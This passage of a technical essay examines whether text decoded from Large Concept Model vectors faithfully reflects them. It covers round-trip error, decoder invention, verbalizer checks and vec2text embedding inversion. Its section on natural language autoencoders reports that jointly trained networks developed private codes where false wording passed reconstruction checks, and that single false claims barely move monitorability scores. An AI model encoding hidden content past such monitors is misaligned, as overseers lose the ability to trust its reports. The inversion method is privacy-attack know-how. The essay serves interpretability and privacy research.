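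A sum of codebook entries also doesn't have to lie near a sentence. Each choice among 8,192 entries takes 13 bits to specify, so 64 choices take 832 bits and allow $2^{832}$ possible sums, vastly more than the number of sentences anyone would write within SONAR's length limit. Individually plausible choices can add up to a vector that no sentence has. Barrault and colleagues suggest that Quant-LCM's limited performance may stem from SONAR, which Duquenne and colleagues didn't design for quantization and which therefore needs many large codebooks.

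Other researchers changed the training objective instead. *Latent Reasoning via Sentence Embedding Prediction* (2025) avoids squared error on the grounds that it blends different continuations. Its main loss depends on the probability that a frozen decoder gives to the words of the real next sentence. Dragunov and colleagues trained SONAR-LLM on the same principle.

### What Meta measured

To compare the LCM variants, Barrault and colleagues gave each model the real beginning of a document and had it predict the next sentence. They used two distances:

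$$\ell_2 = \lVert \hat{x}-x\rVert^2$$

$$\ell_{2\text{-r}} = \lVert \text{encode}(\text{decode}(\hat{x}))-x\rVert^2$$

$\ell_2$ compares the predicted vector with the vector of the true next sentence. For $\ell_{2\text{-r}}$, Meta decoded the prediction into text, encoded that text again, and compared the new vector with the same true vector. If a prediction lies outside the region of real sentences, this round trip may move it to the vector of the nearest plausible sentence. Barrault and colleagues therefore expect a larger difference between $\ell_{2\text{-r}}$ and $\ell_2$ when predictions are further out of distribution.

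They also reported three other measures:

- Contrastive accuracy uses only vectors. It is the share of other sentence vectors in a batch that lie further from the prediction than the true next sentence does.
- The paraphrasing score also uses only vectors. It takes the highest cosine similarity between the prediction and any earlier sentence, and divides it by the same figure for the true next sentence.
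- Mutual information uses the decoded text. GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, estimates how much more probable the readout becomes, per token, when it can see the ten preceding sentences. (The printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, but the results only make sense if higher values mean a better fit.)

These are the results on ROC-stories, a collection of everyday stories that are mostly five sentences long.

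| Model | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_{2\text{-r}}$ | Contrastive accuracy | Mutual information | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-LCM | 0.177 | 0.237 | 72.4% | 0.062 | 1.847 |
| One-Tower | 0.236 | 0.236 | 80.2% | 0.977 | 1.939 |
| Two-Tower | 0.233 | 0.231 | 80.6% | 1.137 | 2.088 |
| Quant-LCM-c | 0.236 | 0.237 | 76.0% | 0.610 | 1.683 |
| Quant-LCM-d | 0.240 | 0.246 | 81.1% | 0.682 | 1.871 |

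Base-LCM's predictions are much closer to the true next sentence than those of the other models, as expected, since its training minimizes this distance. Decoding and re-encoding the predictions removes most of this advantage. On web pages, Wikipedia and books, this round trip added between 0.054 and 0.057 to Base-LCM's distance. That left it level with Two-Tower on web pages, at 0.261, but still slightly ahead of every other model on books (0.264, with Two-Tower next at 0.267) and on Wikipedia (0.283, with Two-Tower next at 0.297). Across all four collections, the distance for the two diffusion models either stayed the same or fell by up to 0.013, while for the two Quant-LCMs it rose by between 0.001 and 0.016.

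Barrault and colleagues suggest that Base-LCM predicts an average that may not correspond to any relevant point in SONAR space. Base-LCM's contrastive accuracy fits this explanation. On average, about 28% of the other sentences in a batch were closer to its prediction than the true sentence was, compared with about 19% for Two-Tower. An average can be close to the right sentence and also to many wrong ones, as with the ten invented continuations.

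The mutual information scores are stronger evidence because they are computed on the text that a person would read. If the logarithms are natural, Two-Tower's score of 1.137 means that the context made each token of its readouts about 3.1 times as probable, compared with only 1.06 times for Base-LCM. On web pages and books, Base-LCM's score was negative, meaning that GPT-2 assigned its sentences a lower probability in context than on their own.

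The decoder does not receive the preceding sentences, so when a Two-Tower readout fits its context, the information that makes it fit must have come through the predicted vector. This is good evidence that these readouts reflect some of what their vectors encode, but it doesn't show that they are complete or accurate in detail.

Meta's test on longer texts gave a similar ranking. Meta fine-tuned the models on stories and had them write whole stories, adding each prediction to the context for the next. Two-Tower scored 33.64 on ROUGE-L and 0.938 out of 1 on a coherence classifier. Quant-LCM-c scored 30.87 and 0.847, Quant-LCM-d 28.01 and 0.704, and Base-LCM 23.69 and 0.482. A token-based Llama model of similar size, trained on the same data, scored slightly higher than Two-Tower, at 34.88 and 0.984.

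### What the paraphrasing scores mean

A paraphrasing score of 1 means that the predictions resemble earlier sentences as much as the true next sentences do. Two-Tower scored about 2 on all four collections. For example, if the true next sentence had a cosine similarity of 0.4 with the most similar earlier sentence, a score of 2 would mean the prediction's was 0.8.

This weakens the evidence from mutual information, since a sentence can easily fit its context by repeating it. After "Inspectors found cracks in two of its piers", the sentence "The inspectors discovered that the piers were cracked" is very probable and adds nothing. Barrault and colleagues report that the diffusion models paraphrase their context more, and that this is associated with higher mutual information. Someone reading a series of such sentences as a chain of reasoning might count a restatement as a new step.

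Base-LCM's high paraphrasing score of 1.847 may come partly from averaging rather than from repeating earlier sentences. Suppose an earlier sentence has a cosine of 0.4 with each of the ten invented continuations. Its cosine with their average is $0.4/0.678 \approx 0.59$, because averaging cancels out much of what makes each continuation distinct. That gives a paraphrasing score of about 1.5, even though none of the ten repeats the earlier sentence. Meta could have separated the two causes by also measuring repetition in the decoded text.

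### What the distances leave open

A reader who wants to trust the readout needs to know how far the predicted vector is from the vector of the text it produced. This is the own round-trip error:

$$e = \lVert \text{encode}(\text{decode}(\hat{x}))-\hat{x}\rVert$$

Neither $\ell_2$ nor $\ell_{2\text{-r}}$ measures how much decoding changes the prediction. $\ell_2$ is the distance between the predicted vector and the vector of the true next sentence, and $\ell_{2\text{-r}}$ is the same distance after the prediction has been decoded and re-encoded. Suppose the true next sentence is "The council postponed its decision". The model predicts a vector for "The council voted to repair the bridge", and the decoder writes "The council voted to demolish the bridge". If these two sentences are equally far from the true one, then $\ell_2$ and $\ell_{2\text{-r}}$ are equal and decoding seems to have changed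 nothing, even though the decoded sentence contradicts the prediction.

The two published distances do set limits on $e$. By the triangle inequality, no side of a triangle can be longer than the other two together, or shorter than the difference between them. If $d$ is the distance from the predicted vector to the true one, and $d_r$ is the distance from the re-encoded vector to the true one, then

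$$|d_r-d| \le e \le d_r+d$$

The same limits hold for averages over many sentences.

Barrault and colleagues call $\ell_2$ and $\ell_{2\text{-r}}$ Euclidean distances, but their formulas square the distances. If the published numbers are plain distances, they can go straight into the inequality. If they are mean squared distances, their square roots go in instead, and the inequality bounds the root-mean-square (RMS) value of $e$. In that case, for Base-LCM on ROC-stories, $\sqrt{0.177} \approx 0.421$ and $\sqrt{0.237} \approx 0.487$, so the RMS error is at least 0.066.

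| Model and data | Limits on average $e$, if the numbers are plain distances | Limits on RMS $e$, if they are squared |
|---|---|---|
| Base-LCM, ROC-stories | 0.060 to 0.414 | 0.066 to 0.908 |
| Two-Tower, ROC-stories | 0.002 to 0.464 | 0.002 to 0.963 |

On either reading, Base-LCM's readouts must differ measurably from its predicted vectors. For Two-Tower, the numbers are consistent with almost perfect agreement but also with a larger mismatch than Base-LCM's, so they don't establish which model has the smaller error.

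Two-Tower's mutual information makes the upper end of its range for $e$ less plausible, because a readout with little connection to its vector would rarely fit the context. But an intermediate value is quite possible. For example, $e$ would be about 0.33 if the numbers are plain distances and the errors before and after the round trip are typically at right angles.

### When decoding moves a prediction closer to the truth

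A clearer sign of mismatch in a diffusion model comes from Meta's comparison of noise schedules, which determine how much training takes place at each noise level. Meta's default was a cosine schedule. Sigmoid(3.5, 0) spread training evenly over a wide range of noise levels, and Sigmoid(0.8, -1) concentrated it in a narrow range. Meta trained a Two-Tower model with each schedule and tested the models on C4, a collection of web pages.

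| Noise schedule | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_{2\text{-r}}$ | Contrastive accuracy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.265 | 0.261 | 75.4% | 1.134 |
| Sigmoid(0.8, -1) | 0.252 | 0.255 | 70.6% | 0.936 |
| Sigmoid(3.5, 0) | 0.307 | 0.265 | 80.3% | 1.154 |

Barrault and colleagues liken the narrow-schedule model to Base-LCM because it gets closer to the true vector but has lower contrastive accuracy. They say the wide-schedule model learns to contrast sentences more than to regress towards the target.

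The wide schedule's predictions were further from the true next sentence than the default's, but the round trip cut their distance from 0.307 to 0.265, and from 0.347 to 0.303 on Wikipedia. After the round trip, the two schedules were almost level on C4, and their mutual information was similar. Someone who saw only the decoded text would have little reason to suspect that the vectors were so different.

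By the triangle inequality, the wide-schedule model's own round-trip error on C4 averages at least 0.042, or has an RMS of at least 0.039 if Meta squared the distances. Here $\ell_{2\text{-r}}$ is lower than $\ell_2$, whereas for Base-LCM it is higher. Both differences are evidence that the readout and the vector disagree, but a test only for an increase would miss the wide-schedule model's.

The predicted vector may contain errors in directions that no real sentence uses. Overshoot from guidance could produce such errors. Decoding the vector into a sentence and encoding it again would remove them without changing the meaning, which could correct the prediction even though the decoder has no access to the true next sentence. If the published values are squared, and the round trip removed only an error at right angles to the remaining one, then by Pythagoras the prediction's own round-trip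 error would have a mean square of $0.307-0.265=0.042$ and an RMS value of 0.205, about five times the lower limit.

The decoder may also have left out specific content. The predicted vector might encode "The council voted seven to two to repair the east pier", while the decoder outputs only "The council voted to repair the pier". If the vote and the choice of pier were wrong guesses, the vaguer sentence would probably be closer to the true one. The round trip would then improve the score by removing part of what the model had predicted. This would matter a great deal to someone trying to follow the model's reasoning, whereas removing meaningless errors would not. The published averages don't distinguish between the two.

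### How to measure the mismatch

Meta could have calculated each prediction's own round-trip error with almost no extra computation, because $\ell_{2\text{-r}}$ already required both the predicted vector and the re-encoded one. A useful test would compare this error with the error for the vectors of real sentences of similar length. Real sentences also have some error because SONAR tends to paraphrase, so a value of 0.06 means little without that baseline. The test should also have the LCM continue from its own predictions. In Meta's comparison, every prediction followed real sentences, which may have kept the errors smaller than they would be in a long generated text.

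Some evidence suggests that such a check can work. In *Forewarned is Forearmed*, Allesiardo, Caubrière and Vielzeuf (2026) found that certain dimensions of SONAR embeddings are sensitive to disturbances and can indicate decoding anomalies. They built a detector that uses the consistency between successive encoding and decoding, and report that it is accurate. They also tried to correct anomalies by changing these dimensions. A natural next step would be to apply the detector to an LCM's predicted vectors, though it might be less accurate on the kinds of error an LCM makes.

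The readout could still be wrong when a predicted vector's own round-trip error is small. SONAR can place two sentences that differ only in a number or a negation close together, so a vector for "cracks in two of its piers" could decode to "cracks in three of its piers" and return to almost the same point. The readout could also be right when the error is large, because the difference might lie in directions that carry no meaning. Anyone using the measure would need to check a sample of flagged and unflagged cases, for example by moving the predicted vector gradually towards the re-encoded one and noting whether the decoded meaning changes.

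## How the decoder repairs or invents content

The SONAR decoder is itself a language model. It writes a sentence $w$ one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on both the vector $z$ and the tokens before it:

$$P(w\mid z)=\prod_t P(w_t\mid w_{<t},z)$$

After the decoder writes "Halifax, Nova", its next token will almost certainly be "Scotia", whatever the vector encodes. In the same way, the decoder can supply a number, a name or a reason that the vector doesn't specify. It may write a vaguer sentence instead, but it can't mark a word as a guess. A fluent readout therefore doesn't prove that the vector encoded everything the sentence states.

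This is why Duquenne and colleagues cautioned against reading their translation scores purely as a measure of what the vectors hold. The decoder's depth matters too. LASER, an earlier sentence-embedding model, had a shallow decoder, which is more likely to require two vectors to be similar before it writes the same sentence for both. SONAR's decoder has 24 layers, and a decoder that deep can more easily turn different vectors into the same sentence.

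When a vector is encoded from a real sentence, readers can check that sentence to see whether the decoder restored a missing detail or invented one. They can't do this for a vector the model predicted, because it has no original sentence.

### How much noise a sentence survives

Barrault and colleagues studied this by damaging the vectors of real text before decoding them. They mixed each vector $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

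$$x_{\alpha,\epsilon}=\text{denormalize}\left(\sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\text{normalize}(x)+\sqrt{\alpha}\;\epsilon\right)$$

The normalize step subtracts each coordinate's median and divides by its interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of its values. This puts all 1,024 coordinates on a similar scale. The denormalize step reverses the normalization. The noise is Gaussian with variance 1 in every coordinate, and $\alpha$ sets how much noise is added.

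The fragility of a text $w$ is the average similarity between $w$ and the text decoded from its noisy vectors, with a minus sign in front:

$$\text{fragility}(w)=-\mathbb{E}_{\alpha,\epsilon}\left[\text{score}\left(w,\text{decode}(x_{\alpha,\epsilon})\right)\right]$$

A text whose meaning is easily lost therefore has high fragility. Meta scored the similarity of the two texts with BLEU and with the cosine similarity of their embeddings from mGTE, an encoder unrelated to SONAR. The cosine score penalizes paraphrases less than BLEU does.

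Meta sampled 50 million text fragments and added noise to each at nine levels, from $\alpha=0.1$ to $\alpha=0.9$. If a coordinate's values follow a bell curve, normalizing leaves them with a variance of about 0.55, so the noise contributes more variance than the sentence once $\alpha$ passes roughly 0.35, as it does over most of this range.

BLEU fell faster than cosine similarity as the noise increased, which suggests that the decoded text loses its exact wording before its general meaning. Both scores fell much more slowly with Meta's noise-trained decoder than with the base one, so fragility depends on the decoder as well as the vector. A common phrase may survive noise because its vector encodes it robustly or because the decoder can complete it from partial information, and the scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

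Gaussian noise is only a stand-in for an LCM's errors, which may be concentrated in particular directions. In a small check, *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) added noise of length about 0.03 to the difference between two SONAR vectors. Even the smallest mismatch consistent with Base-LCM's published distances is about twice that, so noise of this size would be too mild a test for an LCM.

### Which texts break first

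Noise degraded long sentences more than short ones on both scores. Barrault and colleagues concluded that sentences of more than 250 characters could be extremely challenging for SONAR and for an LCM. Short but complex technical phrases were also more fragile than everyday phrases of similar length.

The most fragile 5% of vectors typically came from links, references, unique identifiers, numerical entries and text that switches between languages. Barrault and colleagues suspect that SONAR's training data contained little such text, or that its tokenizer splits it badly. The decoder's language modeling probably widens the gap between this text and ordinary prose, because the decoder can complete "Nova Scotia" from the first word but can't predict the second half of a serial number from the first.

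They also warn that fragile generated sentences may easily become factually inaccurate. Someone following a model's reasoning can easily spot a garbled link, but a readout that gives the cost of repairs as \$92,000 instead of \$29,000 looks normal.

Meta considered using fragility to filter hard samples out of the training data, and tried the milder step of giving fragile sentences less weight in Two-Tower's loss. Computing fragility for every sentence would have taken too much computation, so a small network estimated it. On web pages, contrastive accuracy rose from 75.4% to 76.5% while mutual information fell from 1.134 to 1.103. On Wikipedia, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.7% while mutual information fell from 1.307 to 1.193. Meta went back to equal weights. If it had kept the weighting, the LCM would have learned least from the sentences with the most figures and references.

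### Training a decoder to see through noise

Meta's noise-trained decoder learned from vectors damaged with the same formula. It also reconstructs undamaged vectors better than the base decoder, scoring 11.8 BLEU points higher on the C4 web pages.

Noise may not explain all of the improvement. Meta fine-tuned this decoder on English text from the LCM's pre-training data and didn't report a decoder trained on the same text without noise. The gain was smallest on FLORES (8.5 points), which consists of the kind of sentences that translation models train on, and largest on Gutenberg books (15.1 points). That pattern would make sense if training on more varied English accounted for part of the improvement.

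Noise training does, however, change how the decoder should treat a doubtful vector. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the normalized vectors of two sentences, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and that $z$ is a noisy normalized vector. By Bayes' rule, an ideal decoder would weigh the two sentences like this:

$$\log\frac{P(w_1\mid z)}{P(w_2\mid z)}=\log\frac{P(w_1)}{P(w_2)}+\frac{\lVert z-\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,x_2\rVert^2-\lVert z-\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,x_1\rVert^2}{2\alpha}$$

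The first term on the right depends on how common each sentence is, and the second on the evidence in the vector. If $w_1$ is the true sentence and $D$ is the distance between $x_1$ and $x_2$, the evidence averages $(1-\alpha)D^2/2\alpha$, which shrinks as noise increases.

As an invented example, let the true sentence be "Inspectors found cracks in seven of its piers", and let the version with "two" be ten times as common. The first term is then $-\log 10\approx-2.3$. With $D^2=10$, an ideal decoder choosing between these two sentences would behave as follows:

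| Noise level $\alpha$ | Average evidence for "seven" | Chance of writing "seven" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45 | nearly 100% |
| 0.5 | 5 | about 80% |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | about 5% |

The decoder corrects for a little noise and keeps the unusual number, but with a lot of noise it nearly always writes the more common number, in a sentence that reads just as well.

Discarding small deviations is right if the differences between a predicted vector and a real one are meaningless errors. But a difference might carry content. For example, a vector that decodes to "repair" might still give some weight to demolishing the bridge. A decoder trained to discard small deviations would remove this from the readout, while the LCM would still receive the original vector as input for its next prediction. The decoder's corrections may also explain why the readouts of the Sigmoid(3.5, 0) model fitted their context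 so well although its vectors were further from the true ones.

### What the fluency scores suggest

The decoder's language modeling doesn't guarantee good sentences. Meta scored the output of its 7B LCM with a classifier trained on CoLA, a collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or not. On CNN/DailyMail summaries, the LCM scored 0.767, compared with 0.850 for the human summaries and between 0.963 and 0.973 for three LLMs of similar size. On summaries of long documents, it scored between 0.779 and 0.796, above Google's Gemma-7B at all three summary lengths but below Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

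Barrault and colleagues note that lower fluency accompanies the translation-trained decoder's paraphrasing, but this seems an incomplete explanation. SONAR translates almost as well as NLLB when it decodes the vectors of real sentences, so its decoder can evidently write good sentences. Some of the LCM's predicted vectors were probably too far from any real sentence for the decoder to repair fully. Meta could check this by encoding and decoding the human summaries and scoring the result, since any drop below 0.850 would come from SONAR alone.

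If imperfect vectors do cause clumsy wording, an awkward decoded sentence is a useful warning. Smooth wording is little reassurance, though, because the most harmful changes, such as a different number or a lost "not", don't make a sentence awkward.

Another classifier in the same tests estimated whether the source article supports everything in a summary. On XSum, the LCM scored 0.358 and Llama-3.1-8B 0.687. The human summaries scored only 0.352, so the LCM's low score doesn't necessarily mean it invented a lot. On the long documents, the LCM scored 0.613 to 0.628, higher than Llama's 0.485 to 0.488. The scores don't separate unsupported claims that began in the predicted vector from those that began in the decoder.

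### Controls for a readout

A researcher can separate the two by changing the vector and seeing how the text changes. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) studies a different problem but offers a good model for the design. It inserts activations from one language model into another, and each of its controls rules out one rival explanation. Reinserting the receiving model's own activations left its accuracy unchanged, so the method of insertion did no harm. Inserting random vectors of the same length cut accuracy to zero, so accuracy depended on more than the vectors' length. Other runs paired activations with the wrong inputs.

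Similar controls would suit an LCM:

| Vector for the decoder | What the text would show |
|---|---|
| Vector of a real sentence | How much encoding and decoding change by themselves |
| Random vector of the same length | What the decoder writes when the vector has no content |
| Predicted vector from another document | Which statements would appear whatever the document |
| Predicted vector with increasing noise | Which details change first |

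*Large Concept Models* reports noise tests on real sentences, but none with random vectors or with vectors from the wrong document.

A finer test works on single tokens. It compares the probability of each token given the predicted vector $\hat{x}$ with its probability given $\bar{x}$, the average of many sentence vectors:

$$g_t=\log_2\frac{P(w_t\mid w_{<t},\hat{x})}{P(w_t\mid w_{<t},\bar{x})}$$

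The gain $g_t$, in bits, measures how much this particular vector raised the probability of the token. Here are some invented values for "Inspectors found cracks in two of its piers":

| Token | Probability given $\hat{x}$ | Probability given $\bar{x}$ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 0.60 | 0.001 | 9.2 bits |
| two | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.7 bits |
| of | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.7 bits |

In this case, the vector clearly contributed the inspectors but had little influence on their number. The word "of" also came mostly from the decoder, which is harmless. But "two" is a factual claim, and nothing in the readout marks it as less certain than the rest.

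The average vector used to measure these gains may be unlike any real sentence vector, and the decoder could behave oddly on it. It would be safer to compute the token's probability with several hundred real sentence vectors and average those probabilities. A low gain also doesn't prove that the vector lacks the content. Once the decoder has written "Nova", the gain for "Scotia" will be close to zero even if the vector encodes the whole name. A token with a high gain can still be wrong. If "two" has a probability of 0.40 and "three" has 0.35, the vector indicates a small number but not clearly which one, so anyone checking a claim should also look at the probabilities of its main rivals.

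Decoding the same vector into several languages is another check that takes little compute. If the English readout has two piers and the Spanish one has three, the vector probably didn't specify the number. Some differences are unavoidable, because a language's grammar may require information that the vector doesn't contain. For example, a French sentence needs "président" or "présidente" where an English one can use "chair". Agreement between languages is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same decoder produces all the readouts. The languages should also be ones SONAR handles well. When Duquenne and colleagues decoded English speech, the French translations scored 44.3 on spBLEU, while the average over 200 target languages was 17.7.

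Comparing Meta's two English decoders has a similar weakness, because one is a fine-tuned version of the other and they may share tendencies. *ParaScopes* (2025) looks for information about the upcoming paragraph in an LLM's activations, using two methods that are more independent of each other. One maps the activations to a SONAR vector and decodes it. The other inserts them into a copy of the LLM with an otherwise blank prompt and lets the copy continue generating text. The second method isn't available for an LCM, because an LCM doesn't generate text itself.

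### What these controls found in language models

Several recent studies have run such controls on activation verbalizers, which are language models that describe another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), for example, the verbalizer receives activations in place of some of its input tokens, along with a question about them.

Invention can be very common. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested verbalizers on activations taken from Llama-3.1-8B after it had read 250 one-sentence patient summaries. Three verbalizers trained to answer questions made up a patient's name in 87% to 99% of cases and gave the right name in at most 9%. The paper's own method first reconstructs the source text, and a separate model then answers questions from that text alone. This method invented names in only 6% to 10% of cases, but it mostly left the name out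 and gave the right one in at most 3%.

SONAR's decoder is more like this second method, because it was also trained to write out a sentence rather than to answer questions. This gives some reason to hope that it omits details more often than it invents them, but no one seems to have measured this for predicted vectors.

The same study shows why a test needs a baseline with no information. Answers produced without any activation or text still gave the patient's sex correctly in 70% of cases. The reconstruction method also scored 70% after its final training. This is no better than guessing, so the score is not evidence that the readout conveyed the patient's sex.

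Zhao and colleagues also compared decoders on the same activations. A small decoder, Qwen3-4B, first scored 0.389 on questions about the source texts. Further training, which rewarded it for keeping the gist, the details, and the names and numbers, raised this to 0.624. Since the activations hadn't changed, the first version had probably missed information they contained. Fewer than 1% of the trained decoder's outputs exactly matched its output for another input, so it probably hadn't learned to write generic text. However, more than a third of its outputs had become heavily repetitive, so it was less fluent than the first version even though it was more informative.

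*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) finds that a verbalizer's descriptions of another model's activations may often reflect the verbalizer's own world knowledge more than the other model's knowledge. If the SONAR decoder similarly corrects false sentences, it could hide a Large Concept Model's factual mistakes from the reader. A direct test would be to encode false sentences, such as "Paris is the capital of Spain", and count how often the decoder corrects them.

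### Why a good round trip can miss a false claim

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) pairs a verbalizer, which describes an activation in words, with a second network that turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the new activation is close to the original. Using SONAR to decode an LCM's predicted vector and re-encode the text is a similar round trip, so the weaknesses of this reconstruction test also matter for LCMs.

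Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a successful round trip shows only that the text is enough to identify the activation. A description can identify an activation and still be wrong about it, just as a caption might be enough to find the right photograph in a large pile even if it gets the color of one coat wrong.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this on a released NLA for the model Qwen-2.5-7B. He first corrected the similarity score for chance:

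$$\tilde{r}=\frac{\cos(\hat{h},h)-\text{floor}}{1-\text{floor}}$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction, and the floor is the average similarity between reconstructions and the wrong activations. The descriptions scored 0.84, where 1 would be perfect. Dingeto then altered 1,517 specific claims one at a time, and only about 2% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05. That figure underestimates how many claims mattered, because the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But paraphrasing the descriptions hardly affected the score, while masking their content words made it collapse, so the score evidently depended mostly on the general topic.

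*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) matched descriptions to the correct activation out of 40 in 95.0% of cases, and in 94.9% when one claim in the description was made false. The false claim increased the angle between the reconstruction and the true activation by 0.06 degrees, while using the description of a different activation increased it by 23.86 degrees.

Training harder on the round trip may lead the decoder to invent more content. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that such training made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behavior but also added more unsupported details. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, models the range of activations that fit a description instead of a single one. It kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details in three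 model families.

When Dingeto trained verbalizers and reconstructors together on synthetic data, they developed private codes, in which false wording helped the reconstructor recover the activation. SONAR is unlikely to develop such a code because Meta never trained its encoder to reconstruct an LCM's predictions. The insensitivity to single claims could still affect SONAR.

### Testing one claim in a readout

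An LCM readout allows a more sensitive test than the total round-trip distance. Let $r$ be the vector of the readout after re-encoding, and $r'$ the vector of the same sentence with "two" changed to "three". With $d=r'-r$, the change in squared distance from the prediction is

$$\lVert\hat{x}-r'\rVert^2-\lVert\hat{x}-r\rVert^2=\lVert d\rVert^2-2\,d\cdot(\hat{x}-r)$$

Suppose the predicted vector is 0.33 away from the readout's vector, and changing the number moves the readout's vector by 0.05, perpendicular to the gap between them. The total distance then rises only from 0.330 to 0.334. The number's effect is hard to detect because most of the mismatch is unrelated to it.

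It would be better to measure where the prediction lies along the line from one version to the other:

$$t=\frac{d\cdot(\hat{x}-r)}{\lVert d\rVert^2}$$

A $t$ of 0 favors "two", 1 favors "three", and 0.5 favors neither. In the example $t$ is 0, so the prediction supports "two" even though the total distance hardly changed. No one appears to have tried this method on an LCM, and it would first need calibrating on real sentences whose numbers are known.

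The test would also fail when the two versions are too close together. A random error of length 0.33, spread evenly over 1,024 dimensions, is typically about 0.01 in any one direction. That shifts $t$ by about 0.2 if the versions are 0.05 apart, so 0 and 1 are still easy to tell apart. If the versions are only 0.01 apart, the error shifts $t$ by about 1, and the test can't show which version the vector is closer to.

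## What embedding inversion shows about recovering text from vectors

The checks so far measure how well the decoder's sentence fits the vector. Researchers who study embedding inversion, the recovery of a text from its embedding, search for a sentence that fits better. Most treat inversion as a privacy problem, because companies store embeddings of emails and medical notes assuming that nobody can turn them back into text.

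The embedding inversion experiments measure how much wording a single vector can hold and how much of it a decoder misses on its first attempt. Unlike in the LCM case, every vector in these experiments came from a real text, so the researchers could always check the decoded text against the original.

### Guess, re-embed, correct

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, introduced the method that most later work builds on, vec2text. They treat inversion as a search for the text whose embedding is most similar to the target:

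$$\hat{x}=\arg\max_x\,\cos(\phi(x),e)$$

Here $\phi$ is the encoder and $e$ is the target embedding. Nobody can try every possible text, so vec2text uses two networks of about 235 million parameters each. The first turns the vector into a guess in a single pass, as SONAR's decoder does. The second, the corrector, improves the guess in rounds:

1. The encoder embeds the current guess, giving $\hat{e}$.
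2. The corrector receives the target $e$, the guess's embedding $\hat{e}$, the difference $e-\hat{e}$ and the words of the guess.
3. The corrector writes a complete new guess, which goes back to step 1.

Morris and colleagues ran the first network on millions of known texts and trained the corrector to turn each guess into the true text. They trained it on only one correction per text, but it can correct the same text many times.

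Beam search makes the procedure more thorough by keeping $b$ guesses instead of one. In each round, it generates $b$ corrections for each guess, embeds all $b^2$ results, and keeps the $b$ closest to the target. With $b=8$, each round requires up to 64 embeddings. The method requires only the ability to run the encoder on chosen texts, not access to its weights.

### How much the corrections recover

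The main test used GTR-base, an encoder Google built for search, which produces vectors of 768 numbers. Morris and colleagues trained vec2text on 5 million Wikipedia passages, each cut to 32 tokens, then tested it on recovering passages it had not seen.

| Method | BLEU | Exact copies | Cosine with target |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 31.9 | 0% | 0.91 |
| 1 correction | 50.7 | 0% | 0.96 |
| 20 corrections | 83.9 | 40.2% | 0.99 |
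| 50 corrections | 85.4 | 40.6% | 0.99 |
| 50 corrections with beam search | 97.3 | 92.0% | 0.99 |

All five rows describe the same vectors, which contained enough information to recover 92% of the passages word for word. Someone who saw only the first guesses would wrongly conclude that the vectors preserve the topic but little of the wording.

The improvement depends on re-embedding each guess. When Morris and colleagues trained a corrector without giving it the embedding of its own guess, it recovered only 4.2% of passages exactly after 50 rounds, against 52.0% for the normal corrector in the same experiment. The starting text hardly mattered, since vec2text still recovered 50.0% in 20 rounds from a string of random tokens, compared with 51.6% from the first network's guess. So the recovered wording must have come mostly from the vector, and not from the starting text or the corrector's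 learned predictions of what usually comes next.

Correction also improved the recovery of names. In hospital notes with invented patient names, the first guess contained the full name in 10.8% of cases and the corrected text in 89.2%. Some of the remaining errors were near misses, such as "Rhona Arpson" for "Rhona Arntson".

Longer texts were much harder to recover. For OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 encoder, the full method recovered 60.9% of 32-token passages exactly but only 8.0% of passages averaging 81 tokens, and BLEU fell from 83.4 to 55.0. Sentences in the LCM's training data average about 27 tokens, so the 32-token results are the closer comparison.

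### What a second team could reproduce

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) reran vec2text with the published networks in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*. On the GTR-base test they recovered 94.0% of the texts exactly, slightly more than in the original study. On 81-token passages they recovered 8.1% exactly, which matched the original result.

However, Seputis and colleagues recovered only 4.8% of 32-token passages from the OpenAI encoder, compared with 60.9% in the original study. Morris and colleagues had never released the version trained for that length, so Seputis and colleagues had to use the one trained on texts of up to 128 tokens. Their result is consistent with the original figure and shows that a network trained on one range of lengths can do badly on shorter texts that another network inverts well. A poor reconstruction may therefore reflect the decoder's training rather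 than a loss of information in the vector.

Seputis and colleagues were less able to reproduce the results on unfamiliar kinds of text. Short questions from Quora were still easy to recover, scoring 95.1 BLEU, but biomedical texts scored 8.6, compared with the 22.8 that Morris and colleagues had reported. Seputis and colleagues suspect that the original experiments used several versions of the network and samples as small as 90 texts.

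Vec2text is also very sensitive to small changes in the vector. Morris and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each of GTR-base's 768 numbers. The noise has a length of about 0.28 and the original vectors have length 1, so the noisy vectors still have a cosine of about 0.96 with the originals. Search results got only about 2% worse, but BLEU fell to 13% of its original value. Seputis and colleagues confirmed the trend on five collections. They also rounded each number to 8 bits, which on one collection, ArguAna, left the search score at 0.281 but cut BLEU from 59.1 to 19.0.

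So the exact wording seems to depend on fine differences between vectors that hardly affect the general meaning. This would make it hard to recover exact wording from an LCM's predicted vectors, which contain errors of their own. However, these networks had trained only on clean vectors, and Morris and colleagues thought that training with noise might help. Meta's noise-trained SONAR decoder should therefore cope better, though at the risk of replacing unusual details with common ones.

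### Newer encoders and a smaller search

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained vec2text for two newer commercial encoders and retrained it for GTR-base. They tested 800 texts of each of five kinds, each 60 to 80 characters long, and allowed at most five corrections without beam search. The table gives the share of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

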